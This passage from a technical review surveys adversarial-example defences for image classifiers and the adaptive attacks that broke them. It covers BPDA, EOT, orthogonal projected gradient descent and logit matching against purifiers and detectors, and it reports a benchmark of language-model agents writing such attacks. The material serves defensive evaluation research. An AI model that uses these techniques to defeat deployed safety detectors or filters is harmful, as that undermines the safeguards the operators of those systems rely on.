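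For the purifier, they reported accuracies of 91.6% to 98.9% on MNIST under a white-box Carlini-Wagner attack, depending on the classifier. But under FGSM with an ε of 0.3, one classifier was 98.8% accurate when the attacker had full access and only 91% to 93% accurate when the attacker used a substitute model. Full access should make an attack at least as strong, and Athalye and colleagues list the reverse pattern as a sign of "obfuscated gradients", meaning that the defence makes adversarial examples hard to find by gradient but doesn't necessarily remove them.

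They first considered an ideal version of Defense-GAN that always finds the nearest image the generator can make. Like other attacks that search a generator's codes, theirs searched for a misclassified image $G(z)$ close to the original. An ideal purifier would return this image unchanged, and an ideal detector would measure a reconstruction error of 0. The attack always succeeded, at an average L2 distance of about 2.1, compared with 1.45 for an undefended classifier.

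The real Defense-GAN stopped this attack because its imperfect search usually returned a slightly different image, which the classifier labelled correctly. BPDA still reduced accuracy to 55%, at an L2 distance of up to about 4.0.

Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, later lowered this to 3% at the same distance, by allowing for the search's errors. They used Expectation over Transformation (EOT), a technique for attacking defences that behave randomly. If $R_r$ is the purifier with random choices $r$, the attacker follows the average gradient over $K$ runs:

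$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r\big[L(R_r(x), y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_x L(R_{r_k}(x), y)$$

A gradient from a single run partly reflects that run's random choices, which change from run to run. Averaging the gradients from 20 independent runs reduces this random error by a factor of about 4.5. Jalal and colleagues added a random displacement of fixed length to each generated image and averaged over many displacements. The resulting image and most of its neighbours were misclassified, so it no longer mattered much which neighbour the search returned.

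A distance of 4.0 is large for MNIST. It is slightly more than the 3.81 of the attack on kernel density, which changed images visibly. Defense-GAN may therefore have made subtle attacks harder, but only because its search was unreliable. A better search would bring it closer to the ideal version, which fails at about half that distance.

Jalal and colleagues also attacked a system that rejects any input more than η from its nearest generated image and otherwise classifies the generated image. If two inputs are ε apart and both pass this test, their reconstructions are at most 2η + ε apart. They therefore searched for two codes whose images are within this distance but get different labels, and reduced the system's accuracy to 0%. This attacker is unrealistically strong, because it chooses both images and need not start from a real one. But a loose threshold is still dangerous, because a larger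 η gives the attacker more pairs of images to choose from.

### Diffusion models

Diffusion models produce better images than the earlier generators, so researchers hoped they would also make better purifiers. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, which deliberately adds noise to the input and then uses a diffusion model to remove it. With $z$ for random Gaussian noise, the noisy image is

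$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\, x + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\, z$$

where $\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise time $t$ increases. For L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues used $t = 0.1$ on a scale from 0 to 1. Under the standard noise schedule, $\alpha_t$ is then about 0.90, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32. Diffusion models usually scale pixel values from −1 to 1, which makes a budget of 8/255 equal to about 0.06. The noise is therefore roughly five times as large as the biggest change the attacker can make to a pixel value.

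Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise steadily brings the distributions of clean and adversarial images closer together. The theorem doesn't establish how close they are when the noise stops, and the defender can't keep adding noise, because it eventually hides what the image shows. The theorem also applies to distributions, so it doesn't establish whether a particular image remains adversarial.

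DiffPure achieved 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at an L∞ budget of 8/255, and 40.93% on ImageNet at 4/255. In the paper's CIFAR-10 comparison, the best adversarially trained network of the same architecture reached 65.24% without extra data.

The gradient was again the weak point of the evaluation. Storing every denoising step takes too much memory, so Nie and colleagues estimated the gradient with the adjoint method, which solves a second equation backwards. The method is exact in theory, but in practice it depends on the accuracy of a numerical solver. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) instead approximated the process with fewer denoising steps and computed the gradient directly. Under PGD with EOT, this change alone reduced DiffPure's accuracy from 74.38% to 46.84%.

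They compared several attacks on CIFAR-10. ADP and GDMP are two other purifiers based on diffusion or closely related models:

| Purifier | Budget | Accuracy under BPDA | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Accuracy under PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | L∞, 8/255 | 81.45% | 63.60% | 46.84% |
| ADP | L∞, 8/255 | 66.91% | 59.53% | 33.48% |
| GDMP | L∞, 8/255 | 75.59% | – | 24.06% |
| DiffPure | L2, 0.5 | – | 81.70% | 79.45% |
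| ADP | L2, 0.5 | – | 79.57% | 73.32% |

BPDA, which broke PixelDefend, was the weakest attack here. It is a fallback for when no useful gradient exists, and a direct gradient works better when the attacker can compute one. DiffPure resisted attack well under the L2 budget, but that budget is much smaller than the L2 distance of 1.74 that the L∞ budget allows.

Other attacks gave similar results. *DiffAttack* (2023) reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 46.88% at the L∞ budget, and *ADBM* (2024) measured 45.83% using full gradients and many EOT samples. DiffPure therefore seems to provide real robustness, but less than the adversarial training it had appeared to beat.

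Randomness probably accounted for much of the original advantage. When Nie and colleagues replaced the random denoising process with a deterministic one, robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86%. Under the stronger attack in *ADBM*, a similar change lowered it only from 45.83% to 41.21%. The gap should have remained large if randomness made images much safer, so it more likely had mainly made the weaker attack less effective.

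Later designs are meant to control the denoising more closely. GDMP uses the input image to guide it, but this gives the attacker a second way to influence the result. *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024) attributes a 22.78-point loss of robust accuracy to attacks on the guidance, so it trains a more robust guide. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) still lists the denoising process's vulnerability to adversarial images as an open challenge.

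A diffusion model can also serve as a detector without rebuilding the image. Its network estimates the score, $\nabla_x \log p_t(x)$, which is the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable fastest. In 2023, Shuhai Zhang and colleagues proposed the expected perturbation score, which averages this estimate over many noise levels:

$$S(x) = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x \log p_t(x_t)\big]$$

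The detector averages an input's scores over several noise levels, which makes the test less dependent on any one level. It compares the average with the scores of natural images, using the maximum mean discrepancy, and rejects inputs that differ too much. Each score takes a single pass through the network, whereas DiffPure chains many passes together, so an attacker with full access should find the detector's gradient easier to compute than DiffPure's. DiffPure's results don't show how robust such a detector is, because an attacker has to keep the input's score normal as well as fool the classifier.

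### Why likelihood is a poor manifold test

PixelDefend's detector treats a low probability as a sign that an image is off the manifold, but images off the manifold can also get high probabilities. In 2018, Eric Nalisnick and colleagues found that several kinds of generative model trained on CIFAR-10 assigned higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. A detector that rejects only improbable inputs would accept most of these photographs.

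The most probable single image need not look like a typical one. Suppose each of 3,072 pixel values independently follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The most probable image has every value at 0, and its density is about $10^{667}$ times that of a typical image. Yet almost all images drawn from this distribution lie about 55 units away from it. Song and colleagues faced a related problem with their purifier, which would turn every input into the same most probable image if it could change pixels freely.

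Song and colleagues also acknowledged that PixelCNN detects perturbations that lower an image's probability more easily than those that raise it, so an obvious attack is to look for perturbations that raise it. An attacker can do this crudely by purifying an adversarial image with PixelDefend before submitting it to a system that runs only the detector. In their tests, purification made adversarial images much harder to detect, and the ordinary classifier still mislabelled 54% of the purified images from an iterative attack with a budget of 8/255. However, the changes from the attack and purification together can reach 24/255, so this is not a fair attack at the original budget.

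A more careful attacker could add the likelihood to the loss and search for a misclassified image within the budget. PixelCNN is a neural network, so the attacker can compute how each pixel affects its output. Song and colleagues found its gradients difficult to follow, but they had also found PixelDefend difficult to attack before BPDA was developed. Rejecting images with unusually high probabilities would catch the high-scoring house numbers, but an attacker could then aim for the median probability of clean images, as Carlini and Wagner did with kernel density.

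## Later detectors and the attacks designed against them

In 2017, hardly any researchers tested their own defences against adaptive attacks. By 2020 nearly all did, but their tests were often inadequate. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined thirteen defences from recent machine-learning conferences, almost all of which had passed their developers' own adaptive tests, and broke every one at least partly. Most were no more robust than an undefended baseline model. The group contacted all thirteen teams, and twelve replied and confirmed the results.

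### Finding what a defence relies on

The attacks used only known techniques, including BPDA and EOT. The original tests had mostly failed because of their loss functions. Some authors had reused an attack on an earlier defence without adapting it, and others had written a complicated loss with a term for every part of their system. Tramèr and colleagues worked differently:

1. Read the paper and the code to find the one or two components that matter most.
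2. Write the simplest loss that captures what a successful attack has to achieve.
3. Minimise it, and check that the optimiser is really making progress.
4. If the attack fails, find out why before adding anything to it.

The loss also has to be consistent, meaning that a better value always brings the attack closer to success. With an inconsistent loss, even a perfect optimiser may return an image that the system rejects or labels correctly.

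Two of the thirteen defences show why the optimiser needs checking. One, k-Winners-Take-All, is designed to make gradients useless. It switches off all but the most active units in each layer, so tiny changes to the pixels make the loss jump. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random perturbations at each step of the attack, which reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained version from 50.0% to 0.16%.

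The other defence, based on error-correcting codes, had reported nearly 40% accuracy with an L∞ budget of 0.5. That budget lets an attacker turn every image into the same flat grey. With ten equally common classes, no classifier can label identical images correctly more than about 10% of the time, so the attack must have been failing. The cause was a series of logarithms and exponentials that made the gradients numerically unstable. Without them, accuracy at the usual budget of 8/255 fell from 57% to below 5%. (Tramèr's later proof about detection provides a similar plausibility check for detectors.)

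### The Odds are Odd

In *The Odds are Odd*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) proposed adding random noise to an input and measuring how its logits change. They found that noise tends to move an adversarial image's logits back towards the original class. The shift is usually too small to restore the correct label, but it can reveal the attack.

For an input with predicted label $y$, the detector computes a score for every other class $i$:

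$$\Delta_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_\eta\big[Z(x+\eta)_i - Z(x+\eta)_y\big] - \big(Z(x)_i - Z(x)_y\big)$$

where η is the noise. It rejects the input if any score exceeds the threshold for that pair of classes. Suppose an attack has made a network label a 3 as an 8, with logits of 9 for the 8 and 5 for the 3. If the noisy copies have average logits of 7 and 6, the gap shrinks from 4 to 1 and the score for the 3 is 3. For an ordinary 8, the gap might shrink only from 7 to 6.5, a score of 0.5.

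On CIFAR-10, the test caught 99.1% of PGD images made against a wide residual network and rejected only 0.2% of clean ones. Another classifier trained on the scores recovered the correct label for 92.7% of the attacked images. Roth and colleagues then tried an adaptive attack that averaged PGD's loss over 100 noisy copies of each image. The detector still caught 71.4% of these attacks, with a false positive rate of 4.5%.

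Tramèr and colleagues found the weakness by splitting the score into two parts:

$$\Delta_i(x) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\eta\big[Z(x+\eta)_i - Z(x+\eta)_y\big]}_{s_1} + \underbrace{Z(x)_y - Z(x)_i}_{s_2}$$

The noise term $s_1$ is large if noise often changes the label, which happens with the Carlini-Wagner attack because it stops close to the decision boundary. The confidence term $s_2$ is large if the network is unusually confident. PGD increases this term because it keeps raising the network's confidence. Roth and colleagues' adaptive attack reduced $s_1$ but left the confidence abnormally high. The detector was therefore picking up side effects of particular attacks.

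To avoid both side effects, Tramèr and colleagues picked an ordinary image $x_t$ from another class and looked for a perturbation that reproduced its logits:

$$\min_{x'} \|Z(x') - Z(x_t)\|_2^2$$

With a budget of 8/255, this attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the images. A version of the detector with ten kinds of noise caught only 10%. Running more tests creates more chances of a false alarm, so each test had to be less sensitive. When the researchers also averaged the new loss over the noise, the detection rate fell to 0%. Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran independently presented a very similar attack in *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019).

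Matching logits is much harder when the classifier is adversarially trained. Tramèr and colleagues expected their attack to fail in that case and left open whether the noise test would then be useful.

### Two tests that seem to conflict

Natural images keep their label under random noise, but a deliberate attack can change it in a few steps. In *Turning a Weakness into a Strength* (2019), Hu and colleagues used both properties to detect adversarial examples. Their detector accepts an input only if noise hardly changes the class probabilities and an attack starting from that input succeeds within a set number of steps.

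These requirements are compatible, since ordinary images pass both tests. They seem to conflict for an attacker because an image deep inside the wrong class withstands noise but takes too many steps to attack, while one near the boundary has the opposite problem.

Hu and colleagues' adaptive attack minimised a sum of four terms, one for misclassification, one for the noise test and two for the step count. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the misclassification term dominated the rest. They also found that the code for PGD omitted the sign operation, so the length of each step depended on the size of the gradient. When a classifier is confident, that gradient can be $10^{-5}$ or smaller, and the attack barely changes the input. In one test, PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with the standard cross-entropy loss and over 32% of the time with a loss whose gradients vary less. The detector used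 the same code to count steps, so its count was a poor measure of the distance to the decision boundary.

The new attack had no combined loss at all. It ran 100 steps of ordinary PGD to make a confident adversarial image $x'$, then searched the line between this image and the original:

$$x_\alpha = \alpha x' + (1-\alpha)x$$

If a point on the line withstood noise but was too far from the boundary, the search moved towards the boundary. If it was close enough but failed the noise test, the search moved away. If it failed both tests, the attack started over with a new $x'$. The attack reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector caught none of the adversarial images.

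### Generative classifiers

An ordinary classifier only learns to tell classes apart, whereas a generative classifier models how each class produces its images. Researchers had often suggested that this would make it more robust. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019) built one from an encoder and two decoders. For each class $k$, the encoder draws $N$ random codes $z_j$ for the input, and the decoders turn each code into an image $x_j^*$ and a predicted label $y_j^*$. The logit for the class is

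$$Z(x)_k = \log \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp\Big(-\|x-x_j^*\|_2^2 - L(y_j^*, k) + \log p(z_j) - \log q_k(z_j \mid x)\Big)$$

where $p$ is the code's probability in general and $q_k$ its probability given the input and the class. A detector then rejects any input whose class probabilities differ too much from the average for its predicted class.

In Li and colleagues' tests, standard attacks failed to reduce accuracy to 0% even with a budget of 0.5 on MNIST. Tramèr and colleagues took this as a sign that the attacks worked poorly on such a complicated system. They tried random perturbations instead, and accuracy on MNIST dropped below 50% after a few thousand attempts. Even the perturbations were unnecessary, because the codes are random and the model mislabelled an unaltered digit 5% to 10% of the time. At a rate of 5%, submitting the same clean image 14 times gives a better than even chance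 of at least one error. Drawing more codes would fix this but make the classifier slower.

Only one of the four terms in the sum, the label loss $L(y_j^*, k)$, differed much between classes. Attacking that term alone, with 100 codes instead of the usual ten, reduced accuracy to below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Although this attack did not target the detector, the detector caught only 20% of the MNIST images and 10% of the CIFAR-10 images.

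The CIFAR-10 system had a simpler weakness because it worked on features from a pretrained network rather than pixels. Tramèr and colleagues perturbed each image until its features matched those of a clean image from another class. The classifier and the detector both used only these features, so the attack succeeded every time. On MNIST, attacks succeeded about 90% of the time, roughly how often the model labels a clean digit correctly. The success rate rose to 100% when the random codes were fixed.

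### Asymmetrical adversarial training

Yin, Kolouri and Rohde (2020) trained a separate detector $h_i$ for each class. Each one learned to give high scores to clean images of its own class, and low scores to images of other classes even under the worst perturbation that an attack could find:

$$\text{maximise } \sigma\big(h_y(x)\big), \qquad \text{minimise } \max_{\|\delta\| \leq \epsilon} \sigma\big(h_i(x+\delta)\big) \text{ for } i \neq y$$

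where σ converts a score into a probability. In the "integrated" system, an ordinary classifier picks a label and the detector for that label accepts or rejects the input. The "generative" system has no separate classifier. It picks the class with the highest detector score and rejects the input if that score is too low.

Tramèr and colleagues initially expected this defence to survive because its components were simple and its authors had designed a sensible adaptive attack. But that attack wasted part of its budget. After fooling the classifier in the integrated system, it raised the highest score among all the wrong-class detectors. If the classifier now labelled a 3 as an 8, the attack might raise the score for 5s, which would not help the image be accepted. Against the generative system, it could raise every score equally and leave the label unchanged.

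Tramèr and colleagues instead chose a target class $t$, raised its logit until the classifier picked it, and then raised only $h_t$. They repeated this for each of the nine wrong classes and kept the best result. At a 5% false positive rate, this reduced robust accuracy from 30% to 11% for the integrated system and from 55% to 37% for the generative one. More steps and restarts lowered robust accuracy by only one more percentage point, so these figures are probably close to the true robustness.

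The generative system therefore provided protection, but less than ordinary adversarial training. The researchers suggest it fell short because training taught the wrong-class detectors to reject perturbed images but did not teach the correct-class detector to accept them.

### Trapdoors

In *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019) deliberately added weaknesses to a network, whereas most defenders try to remove them. They blended a faint pattern of small squares into some of the training images and labelled those images with a chosen class, so that the pattern alone could change the network's label. They expected attacks to find this "trapdoor" before any natural weakness because it offers an easier route to the wrong class.

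The detector records the average hidden features $S$ of images that contain the pattern, called the trapdoor's signature. It rejects an input if its own features $\phi(x)$ point in nearly the same direction:

$$\frac{\phi(x) \cdot S}{\|\phi(x)\|\,\|S\|} > \tau$$

With a trapdoor for every class, the detector caught at least 94% of images from each of six standard attacks on four datasets, at a 5% false positive rate. Clean accuracy fell by at most 1.04 percentage points. High-confidence attacks, which had defeated the detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality, were if anything easier to catch. Attacking a copy of the network with the trapdoors removed didn't work either, because at most 6.7% of the resulting images fooled the original.

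After a conference accepted the paper, Nicholas Carlini offered to test the defence. His *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (2020) began with the usual weighted sum of a misclassification loss and the detector's score. This reduced the detector's area under the ROC curve to 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. Shan and colleagues had tried the same kind of loss without success, and Carlini could not explain the difference. The weight on the detector's score may have mattered, since 8 worked but 5 was too small and 10 too large.

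Keeping the signature secret didn't protect the network. Ordinary adversarial examples are supposed to resemble the trapdoor, so an attacker can estimate the signature by averaging the features of those examples. The break took two and a half hours, from first reading the code to the final attack.

Shan and colleagues responded by comparing only a random subset of the features and using several trapdoors for each class. They called their results for these changes preliminary, and Carlini's 2020 paper covers only the original version.

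### Orthogonal projected gradient descent

Carlini's trouble with the weight is typical of attacks that add two losses together. If $L$ is the classifier's loss for the target class $t$ and $s$ is the detector's score, the attacker minimises

$$L(x', t) + \lambda\, s(x')$$

within the perturbation budget. If λ is too small, the attack makes the classifier ever more confident in the wrong label while the detector still rejects the image. If λ is too large, the image passes the detector easily but keeps its correct label. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, call this "perturbation waste". Trying many values of λ may not help, because the best value can change during the attack. The merged function $G(x)$ from the 2017 study needs no such weight, but a weighted sum had become the usual approach.

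Carlini's improved attack on the trapdoors worked on one goal at a time. While the classifier still labelled the image correctly, each step tried to change the label. Once the label was wrong, each step lowered the detector's score. This avoided wasted effort, but the two goals often conflict, so a step towards one can undo progress on the other. Carlini therefore removed the part of the misclassification step that affected the detector.

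Bryniarski and colleagues, who included Carlini, developed this into a general method. Let $g_f$ be the direction that lowers the classifier's loss fastest and $g_d$ the direction that lowers the detector's score fastest. Each step follows

$$\begin{cases} g_f - \dfrac{g_f \cdot g_d}{\|g_d\|^2}\, g_d & \text{if the label is not yet } t \\[2ex] g_d - \dfrac{g_d \cdot g_f}{\|g_f\|^2}\, g_f & \text{if the label is } t \end{cases}$$

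For an image with two pixel values, suppose $g_f = (3, 4)$ and $g_d = (-1, 0)$. Moving along (3, 4) would fool the classifier but make the image easier to detect. The formula removes the conflicting part and leaves (0, 4). Moving along (0, 4) still lowers the classifier's loss and doesn't change the detector's score if the step is small enough. A simpler "selective" version alternates between $g_f$ and $g_d$ without removing anything.

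They tested the orthogonal version on four detectors that nobody had fully broken, and the selective version on three of them. One was the trapdoor defence, modified to leave out some features at random, as Shan and colleagues had proposed after Carlini's attack. Dense Layer Analysis trains a second network to recognise adversarial inputs from the classifier's hidden activations. The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector compares the classifier's predictions with those of a second classifier that sees a transformed version of the image. The steganalysis detector, designed for ImageNet, examines the differences between neighbouring pixels, much as one would to find a message hidden in a picture.

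The table shows how often a targeted attack fooled both the classifier and the detector, with the detector set to a 5% false positive rate. The first three result columns use an L∞ budget of 0.01, about a third of the common 8/255.

| Detector | Best attack in the original paper | Selective | Orthogonal | Orthogonal, budget of about 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trapdoors | 2% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
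| Dense Layer Analysis | at most 13% | 83% | 37.4% | 100% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency | at most 9% | 91.1% | 93.1% | 100% |
| Steganalysis | 3% | – | 98.8% | 100% |

Even when these detectors used thresholds strict enough to reject half of all clean images, the orthogonal attack with the larger budget succeeded between 62% and 98.4% of the time. The steganalysis result is slightly less direct than the others, because Bryniarski and colleagues rebuilt that detector with a small neural network in place of the original ensemble of classifiers.

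Removing the conflict between the gradients did not always help. Against Dense Layer Analysis at the smaller budget, the selective version of the attack succeeded more than twice as often as the orthogonal version. Bryniarski and colleagues advise against applying their method blindly, since evading a future detector may require a different attack.

### Language models as attackers

Tramèr and colleagues argued that no automated tool could evaluate every defence thoroughly. AutoAttack, for example, only partly broke two defences that the group had broken completely, and it could not be applied directly to detectors. A language model might do better than a fixed tool, because it can read about a defence and write an attack for it.

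*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language-model agents could produce images that defeat a defence, given its description and code. The benchmark covers detectors, purifiers and specially trained classifiers. It includes 51 implementations from real research code and 24 that Google had rewritten as clear teaching exercises. The real ones were hard to find because most of the published code the researchers tried would not run, even after a few hours of work.

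An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the teaching exercises but only 13% of the real implementations. The best agent on real code broke 21%, and the ICML version of the paper reports 37% for an ensemble. Giving an agent the paper that had already broken a defence did not significantly improve its results, so messy code was probably a bigger obstacle than a lack of ideas. These results are for models from 2024 and early 2025 and are too old to indicate what current models can do.

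### Two detectors from 2026

Researchers are still proposing detectors, although *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that no defence yet combines scalability, proven guarantees and practical robustness. Arash Vashagh and Roozbeh Razavi-Far of the University of New Brunswick introduced two detectors in the autumn of 2026 and themselves ran adaptive attacks on both.

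*GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) adapts an existing detector to a new classifier. A detector that uses a classifier's hidden features stops working when the owner replaces the classifier, because the new network represents images differently. GraphRectify keeps the part of the detector that compares features from different layers, and trains small modules to translate the new network's features into the form that this part takes as input. Averaged over three datasets, three changes of classifier and four adaptive attacks, its area under the ROC curve was 0.877, compared with 0.840 for a detector trained from scratch. At a fixed threshold, its detection accuracy was 70.8%.

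All four attacks minimised a sum of the classifier's and detector's losses with equal weights, and the results suggest that this sum was a poor choice:

| Attack on GraphRectify | Steps | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 0.836 |
| PGD | 20 | 0.874 |
| Carlini-Wagner style | 40 | 0.885 |
| Adaptive step size (APGD style) | 100 | 0.912 |

The longer attacks were easier to detect here than the shorter ones, although they should evade a detector at least as well. The comparison isn't exact, since the attacks also differ in other ways and a single FGSM step probably fools the classifier less often. Still, perturbation waste would produce this pattern if the extra steps mainly made the classifier more confident in its mistake. A selective or orthogonal attack would be a better test of the detector.

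In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) leave the classifier unchanged and train a copy of it as a "verifier". During training, they generate adversarial images that fool the classifier and challenge the verifier, and they train the verifier to give these images their original labels. The attacks also imitate the target class's "activation signature", the pattern of hidden activity that clean images of that class typically produce. The system rejects an input if the verifier assigns too low a probability to the classifier's label.

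With thresholds set to reject about 5% of clean images, the verifier accepted more than half of the successful adversarial images made by adaptive PGD attacks with a budget of 8/255: 57.2% on CIFAR-10, 56.9% on SVHN (a dataset of house numbers) and 51.3% on STL-10 (another set of object photographs). Two other L∞ attacks, which were not used to train the verifier, gave almost the same results. The verifier still did clearly better than simpler detectors, including one based on Mahalanobis distance, which let through 97% to 100% of the attacks designed against them.

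It did much worse against an L2 attack with a budget of 3.0, which bypassed it about 95% of the time on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The L∞ limit allows an L2 distance of at most 1.74 on images of this size, so the L2 attack had a larger budget as well as a different norm. On STL-10, the L2 attack succeeded only 37.6% of the time.

The verifier's robustness comes almost entirely from its adaptive training, which teaches it to label perturbed images correctly. This is adversarial training applied to a second network. Removing it raised the bypass rate for PGD on CIFAR-10 from 57.2% to 99.8%. Training without the signatures lowered the rate to 51.1%, although it also made the verifier less accurate on clean images.

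## Why detecting adversarial inputs is nearly as hard as classifying them

Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier does much the same job as a robust classifier. In 2022, Tramèr proved that any robust detector can be turned into a robust classifier, and any robust classifier into a robust detector. The detector's only advantage is that it covers twice the classifier's perturbation budget. Both constructions are too slow to use in practice, which is the main reason to question what the result means for real systems.

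### Turning a detector into a classifier

Suppose a detector has a robust accuracy with detection of 80% at distance ε. Tramèr's theorem guarantees a classifier with a robust accuracy of at least 80% at distance ε/2, and the same holds for any other percentage. On clean images, the classifier is at least as accurate as the detector. It handles an input $x'$ as follows:

1. Run the detector on $x'$. If the detector accepts the input, return its label.
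2. If the detector rejects the input, search everything within ε/2 of $x'$ for an input that the detector accepts, and return that input's label.
3. If there is no such input, guess.

To see why this works, suppose the detector succeeds at distance ε on a test image $x$ with label $y$. It then labels $x$ correctly and, for every input within ε of $x$, either outputs $y$ or rejects the input. An attacker now moves $x$ by at most ε/2, to $x'$.

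If the detector accepts $x'$, it returns $y$, because $x'$ is within ε of $x$. If it rejects $x'$, the search is sure to find something, because the clean image $x$ is itself within ε/2 of $x'$ and the detector accepts it. The search may come across a different accepted input $x''$ first, but by the triangle inequality

$$d(x, x'') \leq d(x, x') + d(x', x'') \leq \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon$$

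so $x''$ is also within ε of $x$ and gets the label $y$. The classifier is therefore right at ε/2 on every image on which the detector succeeds at ε.

Suppose the inputs are points on a line, with class A at 0 and class B at 10, and a detector accepts only inputs within 1 of either point. An attacker who can move an A by up to 8 can't reach the accepted inputs near B, which start at 9, so the detector is robust at distance 8. The derived classifier searches for accepted inputs within 4 of its input. If the attacker moves the A to 4, the classifier searches from 0 to 8, finds accepted inputs only between 0 and 1, and correctly answers A. If the attacker moves it to 5.5, the classifier searches from 1.5 to 9.5, finds accepted inputs only between 9 and 9.5, and wrongly answers B.

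Error-correcting codes work in the same way. Suppose a sender encodes 0 as 00000 and 1 as 11111. If noise flips one to four bits, the receiver can detect the error because the result is neither codeword. The receiver can recover the message by picking the closer codeword, but only if noise flipped at most two bits. The code can therefore detect twice as many errors as it can correct. In Tramèr's construction, clean images correspond to codewords and the attacker's changes correspond to noise.

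The theorem also extends some known limits on classifiers to detectors. Tsipras and colleagues described tasks on which any classifier with high clean accuracy must fail on at least a share β of inputs at distance ε. No equally accurate detector can fail on a smaller share at distance 2ε, because it could be used to build a classifier that breaks this limit. (Tramèr's paper prints the detector's distance as ε/2, but the theorem gives 2ε.) Limits that depend on computing time don't extend to detectors, because the classifier built from the detector is so slow.

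### Turning a classifier into a detector

The converse construction builds a detector from a classifier that is robust at ε/2. The detector rejects an input if the classifier gives a different label to any input within ε/2 of it, and otherwise returns the classifier's label.

Suppose the classifier is robust at ε/2 on an image $x$ with label $y$. Everything within ε/2 of $x$ gets the label $y$, so the detector accepts $x$ and labels it correctly. If an attacker moves $x$ by up to ε, to $x'$, and the detector accepts $x'$, then everything within ε/2 of $x'$ has the same label as $x'$. The point halfway between $x$ and $x'$ is within ε/2 of both, so its label is $y$, and the label of $x'$ must be $y$ too.

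Consider a classifier on the number line that labels points below 5 as A and points above 5 as B, and is robust at distance 4. The detector built from it rejects everything between 1 and 9, which makes it robust at distance 8. If some genuine examples of A lie at 3, the detector rejects them all, even though the classifier labels them correctly.

Converting a robust classifier into a detector generally lowers clean accuracy to the classifier's robust accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined 186 robust models from RobustBench, a leaderboard that tests classifiers with AutoAttack. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at an L∞ budget of 8/255 had 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy. Converting it would give a detector with a robust accuracy with detection of about 75% at 16/255, but the detector would reject some clean images that the classifier labels correctly, about 18% of all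 clean images.

### Checking published claims

Tramèr mainly uses the theorem to check whether claims about detectors are plausible. Researchers have tested robust classifiers more thoroughly than detectors, so a claim about a detector is easier to judge once we convert it into a claim about a classifier. If the implied classifier is far better than any known one, either the detector's developers have made an unreported breakthrough in classification, or they tested the detector with attacks that were too weak.

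The check needs a robust accuracy with detection, which few papers report. Tramèr estimated it from three error rates:

$$\text{robust accuracy with detection} \;\geq\; 1 - (\text{clean error} + \text{false positive rate} + \text{missed attacks})$$

This is a lower bound because one image may count towards more than one kind of error. Papers that report only the area under the ROC curve don't give enough information for even this estimate.

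Raghuram and colleagues published a detector in 2021. On CIFAR-10, the classifier mislabelled 5% of clean images, and the detector rejected 20% of clean images and missed 19% of attacks with an L2 budget of 4. These errors add up to 44%, so the claimed robust accuracy with detection is at least 56%. If that claim is correct, the theorem implies that a classifier exists with at least 56% robust accuracy at an L2 distance of 2, whereas the best one Tramèr knew of had 10%.

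The same detector's result on MNIST is implausible even without the theorem. Its L2 budget of 8.9 is larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could often submit a real image of a different digit.

Tramèr surveyed 14 detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied a better classifier than the best then known. The table shows Raghuram's CIFAR-10 result and six detectors from earlier sections:

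| Detector | Dataset | Claimed robust accuracy with detection | Best robust accuracy known in 2022 at half the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST | 98% at L∞ 0.5 | 94% |
| Ma and colleagues | MNIST | 99% at L2 4.2 | 72% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 43% at L2 2.7 | 36% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 56% at L2 4.0 | 10% |
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 81% at L∞ 20/255 | 59% |
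| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 66% at L∞ 8/255 | 79% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | 76% at L∞ 10/255 | 30% |

Tramèr treated these claims as claims about the worst case, though most came from tests with fixed attacks. Some of the gaps are small, such as 43% against 36% for Feinman's detector, and would not be suspicious on their own. Passing the check also doesn't guarantee that a detector is robust. The claim for Roth's noise test was below the theorem's limit, but an adaptive attack later reduced the test's detection rate to 0%.

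Classifiers have improved since 2022, so some old claims might look more plausible today. In Bunzel's comparison, which includes models published up to 2024, the best robust accuracies are 75.28% on CIFAR-10 at L∞ 8/255, 87.28% on CIFAR-10 at L2 0.5, and 62.12% on ImageNet at L∞ 4/255. The leading CIFAR-10 model at L∞ 8/255 uses the method from *MeanSparse* (2024), which suppresses small variations in the features of an already trained network.

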